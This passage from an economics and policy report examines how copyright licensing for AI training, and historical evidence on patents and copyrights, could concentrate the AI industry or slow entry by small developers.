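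The second step has clearly happened, and copyright owners are now attempting the third. In a brief published by the Authors Guild (2026), the authors suing OpenAI argue that training deprives them of licensing revenue. Publishers Weekly (2026) reports that publishing groups that backed the music publishers' suit against Anthropic cited "collaborative licensing markets" as a reason to reject a broad fair use defence. OpenAI (2026) replies in its motion that the law does not recognise this kind of harm. So far Judges Alsup and Chhabria have sided with the developers on this point, and the Third Circuit did not need to decide it. The theory is therefore still a prediction, and Judge Stein may be the next to rule on it.

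The motive is harder to establish, as Lemley and Noti-Victor admit. A company might want to settle a real legal doubt and regard any harm to its rivals as a bonus. A developer that pays for a licence also bears the whole cost and weakens its own defence in dozens of lawsuits, while all the other large developers share the benefit of having fewer competitors. That makes a deliberate strategy to shut out rivals less likely, unless the developer expects to lose in court anyway. A simpler explanation for many of the deals is that developers wanted current or paywalled articles.

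The authors want judges to consider competitors who aren't part of the case before approving settlements, and to give private licences little weight when deciding whether training is fair use. The second remedy would work even if nobody could prove a motive. It would also help Anthropic and Stability AI, which Lemley represents in some of these cases. That is a reason to check the argument carefully, but readers can follow its steps without having to trust him.

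### Would anyone sue a small developer?

Shishene Jing replied in July 2026 that a stricter rule hurts a small company only if somebody enforces it. Questioning engineers and hiring experts costs about the same whether the defendant is a four-person start-up or a $100 billion company, but only the larger company can pay a large judgment. Jing adds that a newspaper that looks like a victim when it sues OpenAI would look like a bully if it sued a handful of engineers. Lawyers make similar calculations in other fields, such as unpaid wages, where they usually target national chains because thousands of small claims add up to a sum worth pursuing.

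The record mostly supports Jing. Only three of the 21 prominent suits counted earlier had a small start-up as the main defendant. When book publishers brought new suits in 2026, they sued Google and Meta (Albanese, 2026, *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*). Authors sued the start-up MosaicML only once it had a rich owner who could pay them. MosaicML released open-weight language models in 2023, and the data company Databricks bought it that summer for about $1.3 billion. The Association of American Publishers' *Book, News, and Journal Publishers File Amicus Brief* reports that authors sued both companies in March 2024 over pirated books in their training data.

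But the MosaicML case also shows why investors might worry. Jing considers the objection that the risk of a lawsuit hurts start-ups even if nobody sues, and gives two answers. The first is that investors should not be much put off if they know that copyright owners rarely sue poor companies. This overlooks that investors profit when the start-up is sold or listed on a stock exchange, and by then it is worth suing. Anthropic downloaded its pirated books in 2021 and 2022, before it had released a product, and agreed in 2025 to pay for them. US law gives owners three years to sue, but many courts start counting only when the owner discovers the copying, so a start-up cannot count on being safe three years after it copied the work.

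Jing also responds that only suits against large companies reach judgment, so any precedent about a licensing market will come from one of those. Ross, which was sued by a competitor, is a counterexample. Even if Jing were right, the precedent would still apply to small developers.

Customers may be cautious too. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic promise to cover business customers who are sued over what a model produces. A start-up can make the same promise, but a customer's lawyers will notice that it could not afford to keep it. Nobody seems to have measured how much investment or business small developers have lost this way, so the size of the effect is unclear. Jing has shown that small developers are rarely sued directly, but not that stricter law would leave them unharmed.

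### The Justice Department's warning of an oligopoly

On 1 September 2026, the US government took up the argument that licences favour large companies. In its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), filed in the case against OpenAI, the U.S. Department of Justice urged Judge Stein to find that training on text is fair use. Such statements give the government's view of a private lawsuit and do not bind the judge. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler thinks the filing was the federal government's first direct intervention in the suits over AI training.

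The department argued that only the largest technology companies might be able to pay licence fees. It thought the result could be "an oligopoly on LLM training" (LLMs are large language models, the kind behind chatbots), with the fees going mostly to established media companies because they own the most text. It said small publishers would also lose, because they can use AI tools to compete with bigger ones. The department did not estimate the fees or how many developers they would exclude, and in a footnote it took no position on whether a licensing system would be financially or logistically feasible.

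Several things about the filing weaken it as evidence. The department submitted it days before the parties presented theirs. Fischer and Flynn (2026), in *Scoop*, report that it surprised the Copyright Office and the Patent and Trademark Office, and that no career antitrust lawyer signed it. The missing signature matters because a warning about oligopoly is an antitrust argument. The filing also notes that the President has encouraged Congress to consider collective rights systems, so the administration is not against licensing altogether.

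The New York Times and other news plaintiffs asked Stein to give the Justice Department's statement "no weight at all". According to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to give the Justice Department's fair-use statement* (2026), they argued that licences already exist and that the fees are small compared with what AI developers spend. Vivek Shah, who runs Ziff Davis, one of those plaintiffs, wrote in Fortune that if OpenAI can find $750 billion for data centres, it can find money for publishers (*Ziff Davis CEO*, 2026).

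That is a good answer to the claim that licence fees would slow frontier AI much, but it doesn't address the department's warning about competition, which is that companies like OpenAI can pay and others can't. To rebut that warning, the publishers would need to show that they offer licences at prices small developers can afford.

Other commentators expect the large companies to lead whatever the courts decide about copyright. Public Knowledge, a US consumer advocacy group, thought that even policies designed to help competition would probably leave the industry consolidated around existing technology companies, because skilled researchers are few and computing is expensive. If that is right, a victory for OpenAI would produce few new frontier developers. Licence fees could still matter for a company that can raise just enough money for chips, because another $130 million a year might be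 more than its investors will pay.

### Licensing billions of works

Sag agrees with most of the department's filing but thinks it neglected a better argument, that licensing cannot work for the billions of works in a frontier model's training data. He says it can work for millions of rights, as it does for ASCAP, the American society that licenses songs for public performance. He expects a market for a few concentrated, valuable sources such as Reddit, and none for most of the rest. The deals in the news cover only a tiny fraction of what a developer needs.

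Rough arithmetic supports him. The Swiss model Apertus was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 15 billion pages at 1,000 tokens each. If developers paid $1 billion a year into a fund for those pages, each page would earn about seven cents a year. Finding and paying its owner would cost more than that. If courts required permission for every page, even the richest developer could not comply, so the rule would amount to a ban on using most of the web.

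A collective licence, which covers many owners' works, could avoid some of these costs. The body that sells it charges a single fee and divides the money by a formula, so nobody has to negotiate over individual pages. Peukert lists three bodies that already offer AI licences: the Copyright Clearance Center in the United States, the Copyright Agency in Australia and VG WORT in Germany. These licences mostly cover internal business uses, such as having a chatbot summarise an article for staff. They do not permit a company to train a general-purpose model for sale. GEMA, the German society that sued OpenAI over song lyrics, has gone further and proposed a licence for music generators at 30% of the provider's net revenue.

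The main weakness of collective licences is that a collecting society normally represents only its members, and most people who write on the web belong to none. Nordic countries partly solve this with extended collective licensing. Once a society represents enough owners in a field, its licence can also cover non-members unless they opt out. A developer then gets permission without having to find every owner. The society still has to find non-members before it can pay them, so the money may sit unclaimed or go to the members. Collective licensing therefore handles permission better than payment, but permission matters more to a small developer trying to enter the market.

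Jing sees a different risk. Small companies that nobody would bother to sue today could become worth pursuing, because a collective body can send out standard licences and demands at low cost. Having little money would no longer protect these companies, but they could at least buy permission at a published price.

### When one seller is cheaper than four

Combining many owners into a single seller can help buyers, depending on whether they need all of the things for sale or could manage with any one of them. The French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot worked out why in 1838.

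Suppose 100 start-ups each need the same four archives to train a model. The full set is worth $1 million to the first start-up, $2 million to the second, and so on up to $100 million. If one body sells all four archives together, it earns the most by charging about $50 million, and about 50 start-ups buy. If four owners set their prices separately, each does best by charging about $20 million, so the set costs $80 million and only about 20 start-ups buy. The owners' combined revenue is also lower, at about $1.6 billion instead of $2.5 billion. Each owner charges too much because, when it raises its price, some start-ups give up on all four archives, and the other three owners bear most of the loss.

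If a developer needs only one of the four archives, the result reverses. The owners would then have to undercut each other, and a body that sold for all of them would end that competition. News archives are probably closer to this case, because many sites repeat the same stories. A collective licence for news might therefore raise the price of training data, while one for scientific journals, where each article is harder to replace, might lower the total. In American music, court orders going back to 1941 address this danger by requiring the licensing body ASCAP to license anyone who asks and having a federal judge set the fee if the two sides cannot agree.

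S. Alex Yang and Angela Huiyue Zhang (2024), in *Generative AI and Copyright*, model a market in which people decide how much to create and an AI company decides how much to develop its model. When existing training data is plentiful, letting the company use it for free benefits creators, consumers and the company. When data is scarce, free use can hurt creators and consumers, because people who are not paid create less. Free training could therefore speed up AI development now and slow it later. Their analysis does not cover the number of competing developers, so it cannot show whether a licence would concentrate the industry.

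Peukert expects a similar feedback loop, in which creators who feel exploited put their work behind paywalls and the smaller developers that cannot pay fall behind. He supports this with a field experiment in which personalised news recommendations lost all their advantage after a day and a half without fresh data on what readers clicked. Click data goes out of date much faster than most of what a language model learns, though, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often a developer must buy new text.

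### Which kind of licence would hurt entrants least?

A licence fee set as a percentage of revenue is easier for a new developer to pay than a flat fee, but whether the developer can get a licence at all depends on who sets the terms.

| Licence | Cost before the entrant has revenue | Can the seller refuse? | Works covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated flat fee | The whole fee | Yes | One owner's archive |
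| Negotiated revenue share | Little or nothing, unless there is a minimum payment | Yes | One owner's archive |
| Compulsory licence | Depends on the rate the government sets | No | Whatever the legislature includes |
| Collective licence | Depends on the society's prices | Yes, unless the law requires it to sell to everyone | Members' works, or more if the law extends it |

A compulsory licence, which the law grants to everyone at a set price without the owner's consent, removes the risk of refusal. Congress created the first American one in 1909 because it feared that the Aeolian Company, a player-piano maker that had signed exclusive deals with many music publishers, would monopolise piano rolls. The licence let anyone make a mechanical copy of a song for two cents once the owner had allowed one such copy.

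García proposes something close to this for AI. An owner could license its archive exclusively for a limited time, perhaps six months, after which any developer could use it at a rate set by law. She would make that rate somewhat less attractive to owners than a negotiated one, to discourage exclusive deals. This would work well against a real monopoly over an archive, but it wouldn't help a developer that can't afford a non-exclusive licence at $50 million a year, and most of the known deals seem to be non-exclusive.

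Peukert prefers a licence that covers copyrighted web material in general and is open to every qualified developer. A public body would set the fee and review it regularly, and larger developers would pay more. The compulsory licence proposed in India is similar and would charge developers a percentage of their revenue, so a small company could train first and pay once it had customers. Such a royalty could also apply to revenue from models that the leading companies have already trained, which would remove part of the head start that Lemley and Noti-Victor describe.

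Royalties on revenue from models are hard to calculate for a company like Google, whose models also improve its search engine. A developer that gives away an open-weight model may have no revenue to share, so copyright owners would get nothing from it. A minimum payment would fix that, but it would bring back a fixed cost, which would be hardest on small open-weight developers.

Setting the rate would also be difficult. In the United States, the Copyright Royalty Board sets music rates for five years at a time, which is much longer than the life of an AI model. Too high a rate would slow every developer, and too low a rate would give writers little reason to keep publishing openly.

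The large developers may not welcome a percentage either. At 5%, a company earning $10 billion a year would owe $500 million, more than one year's worth of all the payments with known totals in the first table. That gives them good reason to prefer flat fees, regardless of the effect on smaller rivals.

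## Did stronger patents and copyrights slow later research in the past?

Most fears about licences for AI training are predictions, but economists have had longer to study how earlier patents and copyrights affected people who wanted to build on someone else's work. Some of these rights slowed follow-on work considerably, and others made no measurable difference. Several of the clearest slowdowns involved small firms or poorer institutions that needed something from a large owner.

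### Too many owners

In 1998 the law professors Michael Heller and Rebecca Eisenberg applied the idea of an anticommons to medical research. Heller had developed it to explain why many Moscow shops stood empty after the Soviet Union fell, while traders sold goods from kiosks outside. Several bodies held rights over each shop, and any of them could stop a trader from using it.

Heller and Eisenberg feared something similar in medicine. Universities had begun to patent discoveries that scientists used to publish freely, and companies were seeking patents on fragments of genes. A company developing one drug might need licences from the owners of many fragments. Some owners also demanded reach-through rights, which give the owner of a research tool a claim on whatever its user later discovers. Heller and Eisenberg expected negotiations to fail often, because each one costs money, universities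 and companies want different things, and owners tend to overrate their contribution.

Royalty stacking can cause problems even if negotiation is free and every owner acts sensibly. Suppose no user would pay more than 1 for access, a share 1 − P of potential users would buy at a total price of P, and the owners have no costs. A single owner would earn P × (1 − P), which is highest at a price of 1/2, so half of the potential users would buy.

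Now suppose that N owners each control a piece that every user needs. If one owner charges p and the others charge a total of R, she earns p × (1 − R − p), where 1 − R − p is the share of users who still buy. Her earnings are highest when p equals that share. All the owners are in the same position, so they charge the same price, which gives p = 1 − Np. Each charges 1/(N + 1), and the total is N/(N + 1).

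| Owners | Each charges | Total price | Share of users who buy | Owners' combined revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Use falls from 0.5 with one owner to 0.1 with nine, and the nine owners together earn about a third of what a single owner would. The row with four owners matches the earlier example of four archives. As in that example, the result holds only if every user needs every piece.

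A patent can also help later inventors. The legal scholar Edmund Kitch argued in 1977 that a patent owner can coordinate the work that follows, so that rivals do not waste money racing each other to the same product. *Patents and Cumulative Innovation* (Galasso and Schankerman, 2015) models both the good and bad effects. Suppose a patented invention makes possible one new product that would cost $1 million to develop. Two firms could develop it, and both know whether it would be worth $1.8 million or $1.2 million. The patent owner knows only the probability of each value and makes a single offer to one of the firms.

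If the high and low values are equally likely, the patent owner earns most by charging $800,000, which the firm accepts only if the product is worth $1.8 million. That fee earns $400,000 on average, compared with $200,000 from a fee low enough that the firm would always accept it. The less valuable product is never developed, so development happens only half the time. Without the patent, nobody needs permission, but each firm may hold back in case the other invests too. In the model, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 77%.

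If only one such product in ten is worth $1.8 million, the owner asks for $200,000 and the product always appears, whereas without the patent the chance of it appearing is only 60%. By this reasoning, a patent does the most damage when its owner can't guess what the user's project is worth, which is probably common with start-ups.

### Papers, mice and genes

Biologists often publish a discovery and also apply to patent it. The paper appears within months, but the patent office takes years to decide, so scientists can use the discovery freely for a while. Murray and Stern (2005), in *Do Formal Intellectual Property Rights Hinder the Free Flow of Scientific Knowledge?*, used this delay as an experiment. They studied 340 *Nature Biotechnology* articles published between 1997 and 1999. The discoveries in 169 of them were patented, on average about three years after publication.

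Murray and Stern compared citations to articles before and after the grant of a patent on the same research, relative to the trend for similar articles. Citations fell by 9 to 17% after the grant, and the drop grew over time. It was larger for articles with public-sector authors. This is decent evidence for an anticommons effect, in which patents discourage later research, but the effect is modest and the articles all come from one journal.

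DuPont, which held the licence to the patent on a highly cancer-prone mouse engineered by Harvard scientists, was stricter than some other owners. It demanded reach-through rights, which are claims on later discoveries made using the mouse, and wanted to review publications by scientists who used it. *Intellectual property rights and innovation* (Williams, 2012) describes a study by Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2008), which found that citations to papers on certain engineered mice rose by 20 to 40% relative to papers on other mice after DuPont's restrictions ended.

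Williams studied the race to read the human genome. The public Human Genome Project put every gene it sequenced online within a day. Celera, a private company, published its own draft in 2001 and used contracts, not patents, to control genes that the public project had not yet reached. Academics could use Celera's data free for noncommercial research, but anyone with a commercial purpose had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access to the database, while universities and nonprofit institutes paid $7,500 to $15,000 per lab. They paid even though it was public knowledge that the Human Genome Project would release the same genes by 2003.

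Celera held 1,682 genes in this way, about 6% of the total. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers per Celera gene, compared with 2.1 per gene for the others sequenced in 2001. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests using 3.0% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the others. Part of that gap arose because the public project had sequenced genes of known medical value first. Williams adjusted for how much scientists had written about each gene before 2001 and still found 20 to 30% less research and product development on Celera's genes.

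Williams also compared Celera's genes with each other. The public project released 1,047 of them in 2002 and 635 in 2003, and earlier scientific interest did not predict which it released first. The two groups soon had similar numbers of publications per year. But scientists were slower to link genes in the later group to a trait or disease, and that group stayed roughly a year behind for as long as she followed it. The extra year of Celera's rights therefore seems to have put knowledge of these genes permanently a year behind.

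Celera's effect on science as a whole could be much smaller, because researchers who avoided its genes may have worked on other genes instead. Many observers also credited Celera with prompting the public project to bring its deadline forward from 2005 to 2003. If the chance to sell data got the whole genome sequenced two years sooner, Celera's contracts may have sped up genetics overall while slowing research on 6% of genes.

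Patents on genes, by contrast, seem to have had no important effect on later work, on average. Sampat and Williams (2019) reached this result in two ways in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, which matched the gene sequences in successful and unsuccessful US patent applications to later research and commercial investment. First, they compared genes in granted applications with genes in rejected ones, because patented genes had looked more valuable than other genes even before anyone patented them. Second, they used the fact that some patent examiners are more lenient than others, which makes a grant partly a matter of luck.

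The type of intellectual property probably explains much of the difference from the Celera result. A patent application discloses the gene sequence to everyone, whereas researchers had to accept Celera's terms before they could see its data. One scientist told Williams she wasn't sure whether the terms allowed her to share the data with her graduate students.

### Did scientists know about the patents?

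Scientists may also ignore patents. In a 2005 article, John Walsh, Charlene Cho and Wesley Cohen reported on a survey of 414 biomedical researchers in universities, government and nonprofit institutes. Only 5% regularly checked whether anyone had patented the knowledge they used. Of 381 academics, 32 thought they had used patented knowledge in the previous two years. Of those 32, four changed their approach, five delayed an experiment by more than a month, and none abandoned a line of research.

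In *Madey v. Duke*, an appeals court made clear that university scientists have no general exemption from patent suits. In the three years after the ruling, only 2% of the researchers started checking for patents.

The scientists had much more trouble getting physical materials from other labs, such as cell lines. About 19% said another lab had refused their latest request, and about one in 14 abandoned a project each year because other academics did not supply a material. They were less likely to get a material if more labs were competing in the same area, but a patent on the material made no significant difference.

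In *Patents versus patenting*, Lei, Juneja and Wright argue that those who clear patents of blame rely on indirect inference. The scientists they surveyed thought the spread of intellectual property protection had badly harmed research. Both views could be right, because a scientist may not worry about infringing a patent and still resent the agreement a university makes her sign before it will send her a mouse. But scientists' opinions are weak evidence of how much research was lost.

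### Patents that a court struck down

Once a court invalidates a patent, anyone may use the invention, so a rise in later work suggests that the patent had been blocking it. Galasso and Schankerman studied 1,357 rulings made between 1983 and 2008 by the Federal Circuit, the US appeals court for patent cases. Owners fight hardest for patents on promising technology, so simply comparing invalidated patents with upheld ones would not isolate the effect of invalidation. But a computer assigns three judges to each case at random, and individual judges voted to invalidate from 24% to 76% of the time. The outcome therefore depends partly on which judges hear the case, and Galasso and Schankerman used only that variation to estimate the effect.

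When a court invalidated a patent, later patents from other owners cited it about 50% more often over five years than they otherwise would have. Applicants must cite relevant patents even after a court strikes them down, so a change in citation requirements does not explain the increase. The increase began only after two years, which fits new inventors entering the field better than publicity from the ruling.

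For most patents, invalidation had no detectable effect. The increase was concentrated in computers and communications, electronics, and medical instruments (a category that includes biotechnology), with none in drugs, chemicals or mechanical technology. This fits Heller and Eisenberg's argument, since products in the affected fields tend to combine many inventions with scattered owners. All of the increase came from patents that large firms had owned, and most of it seems to be due to small firms that began to build on the inventions.

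These patents were also unusually valuable. Only about 0.05% of the roughly 1.8 million patents the US granted between 1980 and 1999 led to such a ruling, so we shouldn't expect a 50% gain from cancelling an ordinary one. We also shouldn't expect that gain from abolishing patents altogether, since some of these inventors might never have started without the prospect of a patent.

### Why the results conflict

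The results for patents and gene data look less contradictory once the user's position is clear.

| Right | Who wanted to use it | Could they ignore it? | Effect on later work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents on published biology (Murray and Stern) | Mostly other scientists | Usually | 9 to 17% fewer citations |
| Contracts over gene data (Williams) | Academic labs and companies | No, the terms came with the data | 20 to 30% less research and product development |
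| Gene patents (Sampat and Williams) | Academic labs and companies | Academics usually could | No important effect on average |
| Patents tested in court (Galasso and Schankerman) | Other inventors | Hardly, since the owner had gone to court | About 50% more citations without the patent |

Patents and copyrights slowed research most when users could not ignore them. An academic who infringes a patent in her own lab is hard to detect and not worth suing, while a company that sells a product is visible and may compete with the patent owner. In clinical testing, where research is itself a business, patent holders have been more willing to enforce their rights and laboratories more willing to abandon the work.

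The field of research matters too, but it can't fully explain the differences, because gene data under contract and gene patents produced different results within genetics. Bargaining seems at least as important. Two large firms can often trade licences, because each has patents that the other wants. A small firm has little to trade, and the rights holder may not know what the small firm's idea is worth. The small firm also has to reveal its idea to ask for permission. Celera was developing products itself, so a company that explained its plans to Celera risked giving them to a competitor.

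The result from *Nature Biotechnology* is the hardest to reconcile with the survey, because scientists who never check for patents can't be avoiding them. The patent owners may have changed their behaviour instead. A university with a new patent may send out materials more slowly or ask for more in return, and other scientists would notice that even if they never read the patent. Nobody seems to have tested this directly on those articles.

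### Cheaper books in wartime

Copyright has to be studied separately from patents because it is much narrower but lasts far longer. Its length makes its effects hard to measure, since books still on sale after their copyright expires have unusually lasting appeal. Changes in the law are also hard to learn from, because legislators often make them in response to lobbying by copyright owners.

The Second World War provided a cleaner test. In 1942 the US government seized German-owned copyrights and began letting American publishers reprint German science books. *Effects of Copyrights on Science* (Biasi and Moser, 2018) studied all 334 books on the government's 1944 list, 274 on chemistry and 60 on mathematics. Publishers bid for six-month licences, so they had to worry about competitors, and prices fell by an average of 25%. The price of a multivolume handbook of biological methods dropped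 from $128 to $84.50.

Biasi and Moser compared citations by authors writing in English, who gained from the cheap reprints, with citations to the same books by authors in other languages. They also compared the German books with Swiss ones, which American publishers could not reprint because Switzerland was neutral. Combining both comparisons, they found the programme raised English-language citations by 67%. Each further 10% cut in price was associated with about 40% more citations. The results changed little when they left out the many German scientists who had fled to the United States, where their presence might have raised interest in their books.

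The reprints seem to have worked by reaching people who could not afford the originals. By 1956, both rich and poor American libraries owned them, while the Swiss books remained concentrated at Yale and Chicago. Citations rose most near the libraries that had the reprints, and universities nearby produced more mathematics PhDs. Patents that drew on the books increased by 15%. The effect was larger in mathematics than in chemistry, perhaps because chemists need laboratories as well as books.

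The programme could not show how weaker copyright affects future authors, because the books already existed. Biasi and Moser cite separate research on Italy by Michela Giorcelli and Moser, which found that basic copyright protection increased the number and quality of new operas, but extending its length did not. Copyright can therefore encourage new work and still make existing work too expensive for some people who would build on it.

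### Cloud storage and data mining

In August 2008 an appeals court in New York ruled that Cablevision, a cable company, could let customers record television programmes on its servers without infringing copyright. The ruling reduced the legal risk for companies that store files for customers. Josh Lerner, an economist at Harvard Business School, compared venture capital investment in cloud-computing firms in the United States and in Europe, where the ruling did not apply. He estimated in 2011 that the ruling had led to an extra $728 million to $1.3 billion in investment in American firms over two and a half years.

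Lerner's finding supports the idea that legal uncertainty keeps investors away, but the evidence has weaknesses. A trade association for technology companies funded the work. The financial crisis began a month after the ruling and may have affected the two continents differently. Cloud computing was also growing quickly in the United States for reasons unrelated to copyright. Finally, Lerner measured how much money was invested, not whether products improved.

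Christian Handke, Lucie Guibault and Joan-Josep Vallbé found that data mining made up a significantly smaller share of academic research in countries where researchers needed the copyright owner's express consent. Among those countries, the share was even smaller where the rule of law was stronger. One plausible reason is that researchers mined without asking where it was weaker.

This is the closest precedent in legal terms, since AI developers also copy works in bulk for software to analyse. But the evidence is a correlation across countries that differ in many other ways. The United States, for example, allows much data mining as fair use and also has an unusually large computing industry.

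### What carries over to AI training

The most applicable finding is that large owners hold back small users more than large ones. The start-up Ross Intelligence is a close match, since a dominant firm refused its request for a licence. The wartime reprints also fit this finding, because the institutions that gained from them were those that couldn't pay the original price. If this holds for AI, a strict copyright rule would mostly hurt developers that are not near the frontier, while the leaders would continue at about the same speed. The past evidence is therefore stronger for intellectual property law concentrating frontier AI than for slowing it.

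A 20 to 30% drop in work on a protected gene doesn't imply that frontier AI progress would slow by as much. Someone studying a gene has no exact substitute for it, but a language model can learn grammar and reasoning from almost any good text, and the opt-out experiments found almost no loss of general ability. The gene results may be a better guide for medical knowledge, small languages or facts that appear in only one book, because developers also have few alternative sources for these.

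The stacking calculation does not apply to most web text either, because a developer can leave out any single owner's work, but it fits music better. A commercial recording usually involves two copyrights, one in the song and one in the performance, and a developer that trains on the recording copies both. If the two copyrights have separate owners, the total price in the calculation rises from 0.50 to 0.67 and use falls by a third. But the major music groups own both labels and publishers, and a group that holds both copyrights has no reason to overcharge in this way.

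Frontier AI developers should take little comfort from biologists who ignored patents without consequences. These developers are rich and visible, and they face copyright law's minimum award for each infringed work, which patent law does not have. Small developers, which owners rarely sue, are closer to the biologists' position.

The permanent one-year delay on Celera's genes may also not carry over to AI. Scientists build on each other's results, so work that starts late tends to stay late. A developer that gets access to a book late can add it to the next model it trains from scratch, so the delay may do its models no lasting harm. But a start-up that loses a year may not get to train another model, because its customers and engineers could be gone by then.

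Investors' reactions are harder to predict from Lerner's cloud study. They kept funding Anthropic after it settled with the authors, so legal risk evidently does not deter them from backing a leading developer. A start-up with one model and no revenue is more like the young cloud firms in that study.

The data-mining result may apply between companies as well as between countries. Where a rule requires consent but owners rarely detect copying, developers that ask for permission bear the cost and lose ground to those that don't. Better ways to detect what a model was trained on would reduce the advantage of not asking, but they would also expose small developers that currently escape notice.

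## Do patents keep new firms out of AI?

Patents have kept some new firms out of software and chip markets, but they do not seem to have kept anyone from developing frontier AI models so far. Companies own a great many AI patents but have seldom used them against rival model developers. It is less clear how long they would hold back if a large patent owner fell behind.

### Why a late patent is worse than an early one

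*Navigating the Patent Thicket* (Shapiro 2001) compares applied research to building a pyramid in which anyone who adds a block needs permission from everyone who placed a block below it. Part of the problem is royalty stacking, which works the same way for patents as for archives. But Shapiro thinks hold-up is often worse because of its timing.

A manufacturer may infringe a patent that issues after production starts, even if it could easily have designed around the patent had it known earlier. Redesigning the product at that point disrupts the factory, may make new products incompatible with old ones, and does not remove liability for products already sold. The patent owner can therefore charge much more than the invention was worth to the manufacturer at the design stage. Some companies will not make the product because they fear this.

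The danger has probably shrunk since 2001. The US patent office now publishes most applications after 18 months, so fewer patents come as a complete surprise. Because of the Supreme Court's 2006 eBay ruling, a patent owner who sells no competing product can rarely get an injunction. AI developers still face some of this risk because a patented network design, like a copyrighted book, is much cheaper to drop before pretraining than afterwards. The software that runs a finished model is easier to rewrite.

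### Patents as bargaining chips

Chip makers patent heavily, although in surveys in 1983 and 1994 their research managers ranked patents among the least effective ways to profit from research, and relied more on speed, secrecy and manufacturing skill. Yet the number of patents they obtained per million dollars of research spending doubled between 1982 and 1992, from about 0.3 to 0.6. Hall and Ziedonis (2001) tried to explain this in *The patent paradox revisited* by analysing 95 US chip firms from 1979 to 1995 and interviewing managers at seven companies.

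The managers said that US courts had become much more favorable to patent owners in the 1980s. In 1986 Polaroid won a case against Kodak that led to almost $1 billion in damages and forced Kodak out of instant cameras. Around the same time, Texas Instruments won suits over basic chip patents and raised its royalties. A chip plant could lose millions of dollars if it had to stop for a week, so manufacturers wanted patents of their own to trade. One company that owned 30 patents in 1990 later filed over 300 applications in a single year, mostly for older inventions it had not bothered to patent. Some negotiators counted each side's patents instead of trying to value them.

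A new manufacturer had nothing to trade, so one executive estimated that it would have to spend $100 million to $200 million on licences for basic manufacturing principles, without learning anything useful. A new plant cost over $1 billion in the mid-1990s, so the licences would have added 10 to 20% to the cost of entry. This is one person's estimate, but it fits what the other managers said.

Stronger patents had the opposite effect on firms that design chips and pay other companies to make them. More of these firms entered the industry after 1982, and patents helped them raise venture capital and protect niche products. When Hall and Ziedonis asked what would happen if the United States abolished patents, managers at both kinds of company worried that fewer design firms would start. Most AI chip start-ups are also design firms. The study left out IBM, Motorola and all foreign companies,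 so it provides little evidence about the largest patent owners.

### Fewer firms enter crowded fields

In *Entry and Patenting in the Software Industry*, Cockburn and MacGarvie (2010) directly measured the entry of new firms into 27 software markets between 1990 and 2004. The average market had about 2,400 relevant patents, which cited patents held by about 600 owners. A new firm might have to check thousands of patents, though it would need licences to only a small fraction of them.

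Cockburn and MacGarvie found that software markets with 10% more patents had 3 to 8% less entry, after adjusting for demand, competition and patent quality. Patents and entry could be related for other reasons, since established firms may patent more when they expect new rivals. But the negative relationship grew stronger after court rulings and other legal changes made software easier to patent in the mid-1990s, which is reasonably good evidence that patents partly caused the lower entry.

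Firms with no experience in other software markets were the most likely to stay out. But firms that had applied for relevant patents were two to three times as likely to enter as similar firms that had not. This could be partly because the applicants had better technology or more serious plans, since a company that intends to enter a market has a reason to patent there first.

These markets grew despite the patents. The average number of firms in each rose from 74 in 1994 to 202 in 2004, while the number of patents grew by about 22% a year. If the estimates hold, the growth in patents cut entry by 7 to 18% a year compared with what it would have been, but demand for software more than made up for it.

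Patents may discourage entry partly by making it harder for new firms to raise money. *Patents, Thickets, and the Financing of Early-Stage Firms* (Cockburn and MacGarvie, 2009) reports that software start-ups in markets with denser patent thickets got their first venture capital later. It also reports some evidence that start-ups without patents were less likely to go public in these markets.

A count of patents is a crude measure of a patent thicket, because promising fields attract both patents and new firms. *Technology Entry in the Presence of Patent Thickets* (Hall, Helmers and von Graevenitz, 2015) uses a more specific measure, the number of groups of three companies in which each holds patents that might block the other two. It counts these groups in 34 fields of technology, then follows about 20,000 UK firms from 2002 to 2009 to see when each first applied for a patent in a field.

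In fields where the patent thicket was one standard deviation denser, the rate of first-time patenting was 20% lower. The average chance of entry was only about 1.5%, so the drop is large in relative terms but small in absolute terms. Fields with more complex technology, measured separately, had more entry, so complexity does not explain the drop. Hall and colleagues reported the same pattern in the version they published in 2021.

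Patent thickets deterred large and small firms about equally, but a firm with twice as many past patents was almost twice as likely to enter a new field. The study measures entry into patenting, not product launches, so it would not count a firm that sold something without patenting it. Fewer entrants are not always bad, because some would only have taken customers from existing firms.

### Trolls and cash

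A patent troll is a company that makes money by demanding licence fees or suing, and sells no products. Because it has no products to countersue over, a company's own patents are no defence against it. It also has few documents to hand over, so litigation is cheaper for the troll than for the company it sues.

In *Patent Trolls*, Cohen, Gurun and Kominers (2019) examined which listed US companies were sued by patent trolls between 2005 and 2015. On average, a company had an 8.6% chance of being sued by a troll in a given year. Having one standard deviation more cash raised that chance by 7.4 percentage points, roughly doubling it. Cash from an unrelated part of the business raised the chance of a suit almost as much as cash from the part accused of infringing. When companies that make products sued each other over patents, they did not target cash-rich companies in this way.

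Cohen and colleagues could not observe whether the targets had infringed. Still, a troll that only wanted to stop infringement would have little reason to care about profits from an unrelated business such as lumber. Trolls also tended to sue companies with small legal teams or those already busy with other lawsuits. Firms that lost to trolls or settled with them later cut research spending by about 20% compared with similar firms. The main data came from RPX, a company whose customers are mostly potential defendants, but the targeting results were nearly the same with data that academics coded independently.

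The study covers only listed companies, so it cannot show how trolls treat start-ups. Colleen Chien, a law professor, found in 2012 that at least 55% of the companies trolls sued had annual revenue under $10 million. Trolls may prefer rich targets but still sue many small companies, because these will often pay a settlement that is less than the cost of a defence. Jing's argument that a small company is not worth suing therefore applies much less to trolls than to copyright owners.

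### Cross-licences and pools

Large companies usually deal with patent thickets by cross-licensing, letting each other use their patents. Intel and IBM, for example, licensed most of their patents to each other, including those they would obtain over the following years. Shapiro, who had worked for Intel, thinks such deals speed up innovation because engineers no longer have to worry about infringing by accident. Neither company expects the other to copy its products.

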